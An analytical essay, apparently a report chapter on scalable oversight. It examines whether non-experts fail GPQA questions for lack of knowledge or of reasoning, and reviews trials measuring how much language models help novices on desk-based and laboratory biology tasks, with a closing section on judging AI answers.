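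*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the relevant field got 65% right on the set of 448 questions. Non-experts got 34%, despite spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted access to the web. Blind guessing would give 25%, so the chance-corrected accuracies are (0.65 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.53 for experts and (0.34 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.12 for non-experts. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed, the experts knew about half the answers and the non-experts about one in eight.

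The experts' score rises to 74% when clear mistakes are discounted. *Sanity Checks* describes this as setting aside questions that the experts later recognised as flawed. However, in the original wording, quoted by the blog From the New World, many of the experts' errors were "mistakes due to the question's sheer difficulty", which implies that the experts answered sound questions incorrectly.

According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), the Diamond subset contains the questions that the expert testers answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts got right.

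The 65% and 34% can't be scores on Diamond, though writers often report them that way, as *USA* does. Diamond includes only questions that the expert testers answered correctly and that at most one non-expert in three did, so the experts must have scored 100% and the non-experts can't have averaged more than 33.3%. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a ready-made version of the test, gives 65% for experts in one place and 69.7% in another. Any expert score below 100% on Diamond must come from experts other than those whose answers were used to select the questions.

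### The argument from failed searches

One can turn the non-experts' result into an argument about causes:

1. The facts needed to answer the questions are on the web.
2. The non-experts had the time, skill and motive to find them.
3. They still got most of the questions wrong.
4. So missing facts were not the cause.

Descriptions of GPQA often take for granted that its questions test reasoning. Vals AI's page describes them as needing deep understanding and reasoning rather than recall or search. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a study of how weaker judges can supervise stronger models, likewise says they require deep reasoning rather than "surface-level retrieval".

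The trial with non-experts supports the third step but not the first, because people who searched and failed may have done so because the fact wasn't there to find. Some knowledge never gets written down in a form that a search engine can match. In one of the five worked example questions on Vals AI's page, a chemist leaving the laboratory complains that "my compounds are on top of each other". The reader has to say what the chemist means, and the answer is that the compounds have similar polarities. Chemists use the phrase about chromatography, a way of separating mixtures, when two compounds travel almost the same distance and don't separate. Textbooks explain chromatography, but students mostly learn the phrase from other chemists. To an outsider, the option about compounds bonding to each other fits the words better.

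Other facts are published where evaluators can't read them. Unrestricted access means that the experimenters didn't forbid any site, but it doesn't get evaluators past a journal's paywall. A question based on a specialist's own research could easily depend on a paywalled article.

Search terms are a problem in the second step. Answering another question on Vals AI's page means choosing which of four energy differences would let someone clearly distinguish two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. A short-lived state has a slightly blurred energy. The blur is roughly 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds (Planck's constant divided by 2π) divided by the lifetime, which is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state. Only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger.

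Answering the question takes one principle, one constant and one division. A biologist could do the division, and could find the principle in seconds by searching for "energy uncertainty lifetime". But the word "uncertainty" isn't in the question, and someone who has never heard that a shorter-lived state has a less certain energy has no reason to search for it. Experts have the advantage of knowing what to look for.

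Half an hour is enough time to look up a constant, but very little for learning a method that chemistry students practise for a semester. A physicist who needs three weeks of organic chemistry to understand the question lacks knowledge, even if the whole textbook is online. Half an hour is also only an average, and some people may have given up early while others read for hours.

Lack of effort is unlikely to explain most of the non-experts' failures, because the passage that From the New World quotes describes them as "highly skilled and incentivized".

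### Selected questions and mistaken experts

The third step, that the non-experts failed, is partly true for GPQA Diamond because of how the questions were chosen: the non-experts' failures decided which ones went in. Suppose, for example, that all the questions in a set are equally hard, and that each non-expert has a 34% chance of getting any one of them right. Three non-experts answer each question, and a researcher keeps those that no more than one of them got right. About 73% of the questions are kept, and the three non-experts average only 20% on them, which is worse than guessing. A new group of non-experts would still score 34% on these questions, because they are no harder than the rest.

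Questions differ in difficulty, so the rule also picks out hard ones. But the original non-experts' score on Diamond is not a good measure of how hard its questions are. The 448 questions were also selected from a larger set of 546, so the 34% may partly reflect the same effect.

The selection rule also mixes different causes of failure and does not favour gaps in reasoning. It keeps a question whether the non-experts didn't know the vocabulary, found the facts but drew the wrong conclusion, or guessed badly.

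Some of the experts' errors may be errors in the answer key. A worked example on Vals AI's page asks about 0.056 grams of iron dissolved in acid, to which a chemist gradually adds potassium permanganate. According to the worked answer, the permanganate finishes reacting with the iron at 25 ml. But 0.056 grams of iron is a thousandth of a mole, and one mole of permanganate reacts with five moles of iron, so the reaction takes 0.0002 moles of permanganate. At the stated strength of 0.02 moles per litre, that is 10 ml. One of the options marked wrong is "One point, 10ml". A non-expert could do this part of the calculation correctly, choose that option and lose the mark.

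Diamond reduces the risk of such questions by requiring the expert testers to agree with the answer key. The larger sets have weaker safeguards, so some of the non-expert answers marked wrong in them may be correct.

Where the answer key is right, the experts' mistakes are evidence that knowledge of the field isn't always enough. The difference between 65% and 74% accounts for about a quarter of the experts' errors (9 of 35 percentage points). The experts had graduate training in the subject and went wrong because the questions were hard. Some may have forgotten a fact, but gaps in reasoning and simple slips are at least as likely.

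The experts' score is also a rough estimate of how the non-experts would score after training in the field. A rise from 34% to 65% would remove 31 of the non-experts' 66 points of error, or about 47%. That reduction can't be divided between facts and reasoning, because a doctorate supplies both. A sheet with exactly the right facts for each question might even help non-experts more than a doctorate would, since experts have to recall those facts from memory.

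### Two people with the same search engine

Even if the facts are online and capable, patient searchers still fail, it doesn't follow that they failed for lack of reasoning. They may not have found the facts, and a failure is evidence of a reasoning gap only if the searchers had the facts they needed.

To see the difference, suppose two evaluators have half an hour and web access to check the AI's answer that codeine will work better than usual in a patient on paroxetine.

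One evaluator reads accurate pages on codeine's dose and side effects but never thinks to search for codeine and paroxetine together, and so approves the answer. This is a failure of relevance. The other searches for "codeine paroxetine interaction" and finds all the relevant facts within minutes, but approves the answer because of a reasoning error, having considered what happens to the codeine instead of the morphine.

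On a GPQA score sheet they would be identical. A record of the pages that each of them opened would separate them at once.

GPQA reduces one defect of using free web search to test whether people fail for lack of facts, which is that a page may simply give the answer. Rein and colleagues wanted questions for which no page does so. Non-experts' failures on GPQA are therefore evidence against the simplest explanation, that they lacked a single fact they could name and find with a short search. They may still have lacked a fact they couldn't name, a method that takes weeks to learn, or the ability to draw the conclusion.

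### Online workers in 2026

The 34% comes from scientists who each spent a long time on a question. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures, based on answers collected from 420 people on the recruitment site Prolific between November 2025 and February 2026. The participants had experience in checking AI output but were not experts in the subjects. Their tasks came from nine sources, including GPQA Diamond.

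| Who answered | Questions | Accuracy | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2023 | GPQA, 448 | 65% | 0.53 |
| Scientists from other fields with the web, 2023 | GPQA, 448 | 34% | 0.12 |
| Online workers, individually, 2026 | Diamond, 88 | 38.3% | 0.18 |
| Online workers, majority vote, 2026 | Diamond, 88 | 44.3% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-mini, 2026 | Diamond, 88 | 68.2% | 0.58 |

Online workers did slightly better than scientists with PhDs, even though the workers' questions were harder. The gap is small for a sample of 264 answers to 88 questions, and several differences in conditions could account for it.

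Xu and colleagues call this condition unassisted because they themselves gave the participants no help. According to their appendix, participants could search the internet and even use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively. The interface blocked copying and pasting, which made it tedious to put a long chemistry question to a chatbot, so probably few people did. Vals AI measured GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the full Diamond set at 80.3%, so heavy use of such models should have pushed the workers' scores far above 38%. Still, some unknown part of the score may be due to chatbots.

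Participants also had much less time than the scientists. They completed 18 tasks in 53 minutes on average, or about three minutes each, and a red border appeared if they spent more than ten minutes on a task. GPQA questions may well have taken them longer than the average task, but are very unlikely to have taken half an hour each.

Xu and colleagues used 146 of the 198 Diamond questions and set 88 aside for testing. They left out items with complex tables, several steps of mathematical notation or heavy formatting, which were awkward to display. This probably removed some of the longest calculations and left a larger share of questions in plain words. The Diamond questions were also selected based on the original non-experts' failures, so new people should be expected to do better on them than the original group did.

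The correct answer also always came first, because the GPQA file stores it that way and the interface kept the order. Xu and colleagues checked whether this had influenced people and found that participants chose Option 1 on 38.2% of GPQA questions, compared with 20.9% on other multiple-choice tasks. They took the difference as a sign of position bias. But Option 1 was always correct on GPQA, so 38.2% is also the participants' accuracy, and it would look the same if they had known some of the answers. The 20.9% figure is more useful, and it does not suggest that these participants favour the first option when they guess. Few can have noticed the pattern, because 420 people gave only 513 GPQA answers, little more than one each.

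The majority vote's accuracy of 44.3% does not necessarily show that participants knew different things. If three people were each right 38.3% of the time, independently, and spread their wrong answers evenly, a vote with ties broken at random would be right about 42% of the time. The actual vote got only two more questions right than that.

The two human scores can't be compared closely because of all these differences, but they suggest that extra searching helps less on these questions than one would expect. The 2023 group had ten times as long with the web and held doctorates in other sciences, yet didn't score clearly higher than hurried online workers.

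The same workers were good at finding facts when they knew which fact they wanted. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, individuals got 79.8% right under the same rules. They got 58.5% on FACTS Search, where some questions require several facts from different places. Xu and colleagues examined the FACTS Search questions on which people and the model disagreed. They found that the questions only the people got right were all simple lookups, while those only the model got right required a chain of lookups, such as finding the year Nancy Pelosi was born and then the winner of that year's presidential election.

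A question like that requires no specialist knowledge, and each fact is easy to find with a short web search. People were still less accurate when they had to combine facts, although either haste or weak reasoning could explain this. Combining facts is therefore a separate difficulty from finding them, and GPQA questions also involve unfamiliar terms and methods.

Non-experts who check an AI system matter most where the system is wrong. Xu and colleagues' totals imply that GPT-5-mini was wrong on 28 of the 88 questions, and that the workers' majority was right on 9 of those (32%), compared with half of the 60 questions that the model got right. The workers answered the questions themselves without seeing the model's choice, which is a different task from judging an answer. But a group that got most of those 28 questions wrong is poorly placed to catch the model's errors on them.

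Xu and colleagues attribute failures on GPQA to knowledge gaps and recommend recruiting experts. They based this explanation on reading a dozen questions from a separate experiment in which participants had help with parts of each problem. They did not give anyone the missing facts to see whether the errors went away.

### Does GPQA test recall or reasoning?

From the New World criticizes companies, Anthropic in particular, for listing GPQA as a test of reasoning. It argues that the point of the test is that generalists can't solve the questions, so GPQA must measure highly specific expertise. A good reasoner without that expertise fails, and a model's high score is therefore no evidence of superhuman reasoning.

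Clever people with web access get the questions wrong. In its description, Vals AI infers from this that the questions must require reasoning, while From the New World infers that they must require knowledge. The failures support neither conclusion, because the same people would also fail questions that require both.

From the New World correctly says that most of these questions require expertise, but it wrongly treats expertise as a store of facts. In a comment on the post, a reader with a PhD in organic chemistry discussed a question whose answer was 16. The reader thought that most organic chemists would get 16 only by writing out all the possible forms of the molecules, "and maybe not even then". Someone who knows the chemistry and still miscounts has made a reasoning error.

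In one of the worked examples, 1 in 400 people have a recessive disease, and the task is to find the proportion who carry the gene without developing the disease. The question names the relevant rule, the Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium, so anyone can look up the formula. The disease gene has a frequency of 0.05 (the square root of 1/400) and the normal gene 0.95, so the answer is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 38/400. A person who knows the formula but forgets the 2 gets 19/400, which is one of the wrong options.

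In another example, the reader must choose which of four proteins is least likely to pass a mutation from father to child. The reader needs to know that children inherit mitochondria, the cell's energy producers, almost entirely from their mothers, and that only one of the four proteins has its gene in the mitochondria's own DNA. Answering takes hardly any reasoning beyond these two facts, so the question tests recall, or the ability to see which facts to look up.

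Vals AI's scores for AI models give some further evidence. Its list includes ten models tested both with and without extended thinking, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. Nine scored higher with it. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 79.6% to 85.9%, DeepSeek V3.2 from 76.3% to 80.3%, and Grok 4 Fast from 62.1% to 85.3%. The tenth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 81.6% to 76.5%. None of these models could look anything up in the extra time, so any gains came from working longer with what they had already learned.

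If GPQA tested only recall, extended thinking should not help models so much. But writing at length may also help a model recall facts it would otherwise have missed, and developers may train the versions with and without extended thinking differently. Scores without extended thinking were already high, which fits the view that knowing the subject is enough to answer a large share of the questions. GPQA seems to contain some questions that need mainly knowledge and others that need both knowledge and reasoning. No one has published the proportions for people, and they can't be worked out from a total score. Experiments that give models the relevant facts for GPQA questions come closer to measuring them.

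### When the model overtakes the experts

When GPQA appeared, the best models still scored between the non-experts and the experts, as sandwiching requires. *Sanity Checks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39%, compared with 34% for the non-experts and 65% for the experts.

GPQA Diamond did not stay hard for AI models for long. Burnham recalls a big jump in scores around the release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which Vals AI measured at 73.2%. He considers the test saturated since the winter of 2025, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to tell good models apart. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led its last list, from 1 September 2026, with 95.5%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* has since put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, or about seven of the 198 questions wrong.

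A non-expert can now score 96% by copying the model's answers. To do better, they would have to find the model's seven or so errors without changing its correct answers, and scientists from other fields get most such questions wrong by themselves. An expert would have much the same problem. An expert who is right 70% of the time and overrules the model at every disagreement would lower the score to 70%.

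Researchers can still use the Diamond answer key to mark a non-expert's work, because several specialists agreed on each answer. In the 2022 experiment, people working with the model did better than either alone, but oversight can hardly produce that kind of improvement when the model starts at 96%.

Researchers can use an older model to restore the order, in which the model scores above the non-experts and below the experts. GPT-4o, for example, still fits, with scores between 50% and 54% in Vals AI's tests. But people would then be learning to catch the mistakes of a system that few still use, and newer models may make different mistakes.

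*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution*, which uses models in all the roles, instead filters existing questions from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and a broader collection called SuperGPQA. Its "natural disagreement filter" keeps questions on which two strong models disagree. Applied to two pairings of models, it left 620 cases for a judge to decide. The filter makes old questions usable again, but the selection depends on the models used, and a later pair might agree on most of them.

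New questions of the same type would probably not stay useful for long either. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) uses GPQA as its main example of a benchmark design that no longer works, in which text-only questions are easy to grade and human experts can solve them within hours but models can't. It suggests giving up at least one of these features, for instance by choosing tasks with no simple right answer or problems that no human has solved. Either choice would make a sandwiching study harder to run, because experts would have to judge each result by hand if there were no simple right answer, and no expert would know the answer to an unsolved problem.

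## Novices with a language model compared with novices with only the web

The scientists who attempted GPQA searched the web, while the participants in the 2022 chat experiment questioned a model but couldn't look anything up. More recent experiments let everyone search the web and give some participants a model as well. The model's uplift is how much better the participants with the model perform than those without it.

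### Uplift as a measure

Researchers use the word "uplift" in several ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that a RAND paper counts any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute links the term to people who want to do harm. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one version of a model to the next. Much of the research concerns biology, because governments and AI companies worry that models could help untrained people misuse it. These trials also show how far capable people without training can get with a model, and where they go wrong.

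An uplift figure depends on the people as well as the model. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a senior author of one such trial points out that it measured the model's capability combined with the participants' ability to use it. The choice of model also matters a great deal. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares past trials. In one from 2024, OpenAI gave GPT-4 to some of a group of 50 experts and 50 students, and the benefit was mild at most and not statistically significant. A later trial found an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, two models that Anthropic released together.

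### Eight sets of biology tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices using language models and web search with novices using only web search. Most of the researchers worked at the data company Scale AI or the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Participants worked on eight sets of biology tasks, all of which could be done at a desk. In the assisted condition, they could question several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, or ask Google's Deep Research tool for a written report.

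Ten participants from mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They switched between the two conditions after each task, so the comparison doesn't depend on one group being more able than the other. Another 47 participants, who had STEM backgrounds and could program in Python, did the coding tasks and one long virology problem. Each stayed in a single condition and typically did one task.

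The time limit was an hour and a half for most multiple-choice questions and 13 hours for the virology problem. Every 30 minutes, participants submitted their best answer so far and their confidence in it.

Keeping AI out of the web-only condition is difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, warns that search engines now build AI into their results and that participants can easily use a chatbot outside the study. Zhang and colleagues had web-only participants use Google's plain "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. They couldn't rule out private use of a model, but most of those who did the written tasks were staff working in person for an hourly wage, who got no bonus for correct answers and so had little reason to cheat. Any hidden use would have made the models' uplift look smaller than it was.

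A bigger limitation is that the data for six of the eight sets come from the same ten people. Each answered many questions, so the results are fairly precise for those ten but less informative about novices in general.

### Why an odds ratio of 4.16 is not four times the accuracy

Participants did better with models on seven of the eight sets. Zhang and colleagues estimate the overall effect as an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Statistically adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% without a model to over 17% with one.

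An accuracy of 17% is about 3.4 times an accuracy of 5%, but they describe novices as 4.16 times more accurate, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* repeats the figure as a gain in accuracy. The figure is consistent with a ratio of odds, where the odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, or p/(1 − p). At 5% accuracy the odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which converts back to an accuracy of 0.219/1.219, or 18%.

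The gap between the two kinds of ratio widens as questions get easier:

| Accuracy without a model | Accuracy after multiplying the odds by 4.16 | Ratio of accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 97% | 1.1 |

Statisticians use odds ratios partly because they work at any starting accuracy, whereas someone who is right half the time can't become four times as accurate. For oversight, percentages are more informative. Models raised novices' accuracy by about 12 percentage points, but novices who had them still got more than 80% of the answers wrong.

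### Comparing novices with experts

Zhang and colleagues compared the novices with experts on four of the test sets, and the table gives the scores for three. The experts could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

| Test | Novices, web only | Novices with models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Human pathogens | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |
| Molecular biology | below 0.253 | 0.253 | 0.325 |

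Novices with models outscored the experts on virology and pathogens, and also on the set that the table leaves out. On molecular biology they scored lower than the experts, and the best model alone scored 0.492, well above both groups.

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, so some of the novices' lead may come from the extra time. The experts also had no model, so the scores don't show that a novice with a model can match an expert with one.

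The marking also makes differences look larger than they are. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a participant scores only by picking every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing at random on each statement would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten. A score of 0.051 could therefore come from someone who knew something about most of the statements.

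If every virology question had five equally hard statements, and participants judged each one independently, someone who was right about 55% of the statements would get 5% of whole questions right (0.55⁵), which is the web-only score. The assisted novices' score would correspond to 77% of statements and the experts' to 74%. By this estimate, which is rough because real questions vary in length and difficulty, models raised novices' accuracy per statement by about 22 percentage points and put them about three points ahead of the experts. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many selections each participant would have to change to reach the correct answer, and participants with models were closer at every half-hourly checkpoint.

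### What the models added to the web

Because both groups could search, the uplift can't come simply from access to web pages. The half-hourly answers support this, since on most of the sets scores kept improving over time with models but stayed nearly flat without them. The GPQA scientists' half hour might have been too short to find what they needed, but the novices without models usually had an hour more and gained little from it, apparently because they ran out of useful searches early.

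It is harder to say what the models did supply, because a single reply can provide facts, pick out the relevant ones and finish the reasoning. One evaluator checking the codeine question could ask a model only for a fact, such as what paroxetine does to the enzyme CYP2D6. Another could ask what to watch for in a patient who takes both drugs, and learn of an interaction they had never suspected. A third could paste in the whole question and copy the conclusion. All three would get the answer right, so the measured uplift would be the same.

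Participants used the models in all of these ways. Zhang and colleagues found that 93.5% of those with models used them for research and 80.5% asked for a direct answer to a key question at some point. When participants named the most useful kind of help after each task, they chose explanations of concepts 35% of the time, finding information 25% and spotting errors 12%. An explanation of a concept usually contains both facts and reasoning, so even the most common answer doesn't show which of the two participants needed.

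Zhang and colleagues suspect that correcting errors explains more of the gain than finding information does. In their analysis of participants' written responses, access to a model increased mentions of a major correction by 37 percentage points, but made no significant difference to independent research. If they are right, the models helped people who had reasoned incorrectly as well as people who lacked facts. But the confidence interval for that increase runs from 6 to 67 points, and the analysis does not link particular corrections to correct answers. Some major corrections may also have replaced a wrong fact rather than fixed faulty reasoning.

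Restricting what novices can ask the model would give clearer evidence of whether the uplift comes from facts or reasoning. Researchers could let one group ask only for definitions and facts, and let another ask anything. If the restricted group did just as well, the uplift would probably come from facts. Researchers would have to check the replies, though, because a model's answer to a factual question often includes the conclusion.

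### The task that came with its source

Zhang and colleagues did something close to this by accident. For the long virology problem, they gave participants in both conditions the published paper describing the method behind the task, and up to two hours to learn from it before starting the problem's six parts. This was the only set on which models brought no advantage. The web-only group scored 0.582 and the group with models scored 0.534, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups did equally well on the first part. The group with models was ahead on the fourth, and the web-only group was ahead on the second, third and fifth.

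Zhang and colleagues think the paper explains the result, because with it novices had to interpret the right literature rather than search for it. On this account, novices with only the web usually fail because they don't find or recognise the right source, and models usually help by making up for that, so they add little once everyone has the source.

This suggests that the novices lacked knowledge. Both groups still had to work out how the paper applied to the problem, so if models mainly helped by reasoning better than novices, the group with models should have stayed ahead. Instead, the web-only group scored at least as high.

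It is weak evidence, however. Nobody attempted the same problem without the paper, so there is no measure of how much the paper improved anyone's score. The problem also differs from the multiple-choice sets in almost every other respect. It was much longer, graders marked it against a list of criteria, and the participants had STEM backgrounds. People with such backgrounds may need less help, but that can't be the whole explanation, because others from the same group scored 0.778 with models and 0.167 without them on one of the coding tasks. On another coding task, participants scored zero both with and without models, so a model's advantage can disappear for reasons unrelated to a supplied paper.

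The group was also small. About 15 people attempted the problem, which leaves seven or eight in each condition. With so few, one or two unusually able people in the web-only condition could hide a real benefit from the models.

Zhang and colleagues also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions for the last part, so they had to drop three of its ten marking criteria. Both conditions had the same instructions, so the omission didn't favour either one, but it removed a part of the problem where models might have helped. When the researchers tested four models without participants, two refused most or all of the prompts for this problem. If participants met similar refusals, they had less help than on the other sets, and the advantage might have shrunk even without the paper.

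A published paper contains reasoning as well as facts, and it shows which facts matter. Participants who followed a worked method may have avoided reasoning that they couldn't have done themselves. Even so, the web-only group missed about 42% of the marks, perhaps because they failed to reason from the paper to the answer or needed facts that it didn't contain.

A study could settle much of this by comparing four groups of novices, given the paper, a model, both, or neither. If the paper alone raised scores as much as the model alone, and having both raised them no further, that would be good evidence that the model helps mainly by supplying the knowledge in the paper.

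### Why novices scored below the models they used

On most question sets, the best model alone scored higher than novices who could consult several models. On molecular biology it scored 0.492 against the novices' 0.253, and on LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology research, 0.605 against 0.422. The novices could have scored much higher by copying the best model's answers.

The novices had no way of knowing which model was best, so the average model is a fairer comparison. It scored 0.411 on the pathogen test, almost the same as the novices' 0.413. About half of the participants with models expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Someone with training could check the answers against what they already know, but a novice has to choose by other signs, such as how detailed or confident an answer sounds.

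Most participants (83.1%) tried to verify what the models told them. Checking is desirable in an evaluator, but it can lower the score when the checker knows less than the model. All-or-nothing marking makes this worse. If a novice copied the best model's answers on molecular biology but wrongly changed one statement in ten, only 59% of the model's correct answers would remain correct, with five statements to a question (0.9⁵). The score would drop from 0.492 to 0.29, which is close to what participants scored.

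Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models performed better, and Recchia and colleagues' participants would have done better by copying the model's answers. Both results suggest that novices' corrections do more harm than good when they know little about the subject. This doesn't show that novices reason badly, because a person can check each step of an argument carefully and still reject a true premise that sounds unlikely.

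Humanity's Last Exam appears to be the exception. Novices with models scored 0.278 on it, while the best model alone scored 0.211 and the average model alone scored 0.107. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on less structured questions.

More mundane explanations are also possible. A few participants found the exam questions posted in full online and may have found the answers too. The researchers stopped collecting responses early because participants had found the questions.

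The study also used only 18 of the questions, with one participant for each. A score of 0.278 matches five correct answers out of 18. If so, the lead over the best model is about one question, and a single answer found online could account for it.

The exam was also designed to be unusually hard for models. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which introduced it, contributors tested each question on several leading models before submitting it, and the organisers rejected any that the models could answer. GPQA Diamond instead favours questions that non-experts got wrong. Zhang and colleagues' participants had newer models than those used to filter the exam, but new models probably share some of the old ones' weaknesses. A person with web access might well add more to a model's answers on such questions than on ordinary ones.

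Participants in both conditions were far too confident. When they said they were 100% sure, those with models were right only about 45% of the time, and those with only the web about 35%. Complete confidence was therefore slightly more reliable with models, unlike in the 2022 experiment, where calibration on the exam questions got worse. But participants with models gave confidence ratings clustered near the top of the scale, while the others' ratings were more spread out. An overseer who accepted every answer a novice felt sure of would therefore accept more answers from people with models, and more than half of those answers would be wrong.

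### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Desk tasks don't test tacit manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices with practical laboratory work. The study recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques, and randomly assigned 77 to use models and the web and 76 to use the web alone.

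Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. Participants then worked through up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that began with measuring small volumes of liquid and progressed to growing human cells and assembling pieces of DNA. The researchers stated the goal of each task but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Firewalls blocked language models for the web-only group. Four members of that group admitted in the exit survey that they had occasionally used AI, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

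Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the main outcome, as did five of the 76 without models (6.6%). Experts and professional forecasters had predicted 27% with models and 12% without. According to METR's post, the result surprised most experts because o3 had already outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, but at the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The interval does exclude a ratio of 3.4, the gain that Zhang and colleagues found in desk-based tasks.

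Models looked most useful for cell culture, where participants had to keep human cells alive and growing through three transfers to fresh containers. With models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% without (P = 0.059 on a one-sided test, just short of the usual threshold for significance). Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who completed the study as planned, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable because the people who completed the study may have differed between the groups, despite random assignment at the start.

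One reading of the trial is that models supply knowledge but can't convey through text the tacit skill that laboratory work requires. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn sterile technique or what healthy cells look like better from a demonstration than from a chat. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a smaller pilot study, similarly describes the interaction between AI, people and equipment as a likely source of failure.

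But more than half of the novices with only the web succeeded at cell culture, which was supposed to be the task that most needed tacit skill. Hong and colleagues had expected far fewer to succeed. Evidently, videos and unlimited attempts can provide at least some of the know-how that researchers traditionally pass on in person.

The trial also provides slight evidence about reasoning. Participants took a nonverbal reasoning test beforehand, and in the web-only group, those with higher scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture. This advantage was almost as large in the group with models. One step up on the reasoning scale multiplied the odds of success by 1.95 without models and by 1.84 with them, and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.90). If models did people's reasoning for them, the advantage should have been smaller in the group with models, but a single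 task with this many people can't rule out a modest reduction.

Many of the novices failed at DNA assembly. Before starting the lab work, participants had to work out at a computer which of the supplied pieces would fit together and by what method. Under the original coding, 56 of the 60 people with models who asked for materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 of them succeeded, so the obstacle seemed to be clumsy laboratory work.

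Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and found otherwise. Many participants had asked for the right pieces along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and four more had the right pieces but the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

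So 31 of the 48 failures involved a plan that would have failed however skilfully it was carried out. The models had often given wrong advice, and the participants hadn't caught it. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the background knowledge to recognise a wrong or incomplete reply, or to know what to ask next. That would be a knowledge gap, but the files participants were given also contained the necessary information, and someone who knew how to read them could have worked out the answer. Some participants may not have known how to do this, or may have known how but made mistakes.

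Bad plans explain only some of the 31 failures. If these people had started with a good plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate as the others, about 13 would have completed the task. The other 18 would still have failed at the bench, so they needed better lab skills as well as better advice.

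## Judging an answer one could not have produced

The novices in the uplift trials had to come up with answers, even if a model did much of the work. An overseer usually decides whether to accept an answer the AI has already given. Most of the evidence on non-experts comes from people answering questions, so it applies only partly to people judging answers.

### When checking is easier than answering

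*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training models for tasks with no fixed right answer, argues that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one because it means looking at one possibility, when producing one usually means searching through many. It adds that anyone who can check answers can also produce them, by proposing candidates and testing each in turn. For an essay this search might never end, but a GPQA question has only four options. Someone who could reliably tell whether each option was right would score 100%, so the scientists who scored 34% can't have been reliable judges of those options.

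A real answer usually comes with reasons, which give an evaluator more to check. Suppose an AI system says that codeine will relieve pain less well in a patient on paroxetine, because the body has to convert codeine to morphine and paroxetine blocks the enzyme that does this. An evaluator who would never have thought of the enzyme can look up each claim in a few minutes, because they know from the answer what to search for.

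Suppose the system answers "better" and explains that paroxetine slows the breakdown of codeine, so more codeine stays in the blood. A careful evaluator looks this up and finds that blockers like paroxetine can raise codeine levels. But the explanation wrongly leaves out morphine, and checking the stated steps won't reveal the missing one. The evaluator may end up more confident in the wrong answer.

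Good writing makes an answer harder to judge. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) points out that people easily accept fluent, logical-sounding output as valid and feel less need to question it. A habit of checking may not help much. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students endorsed verifying AI output, but they reported less growth in their ability to judge whether it was accurate.

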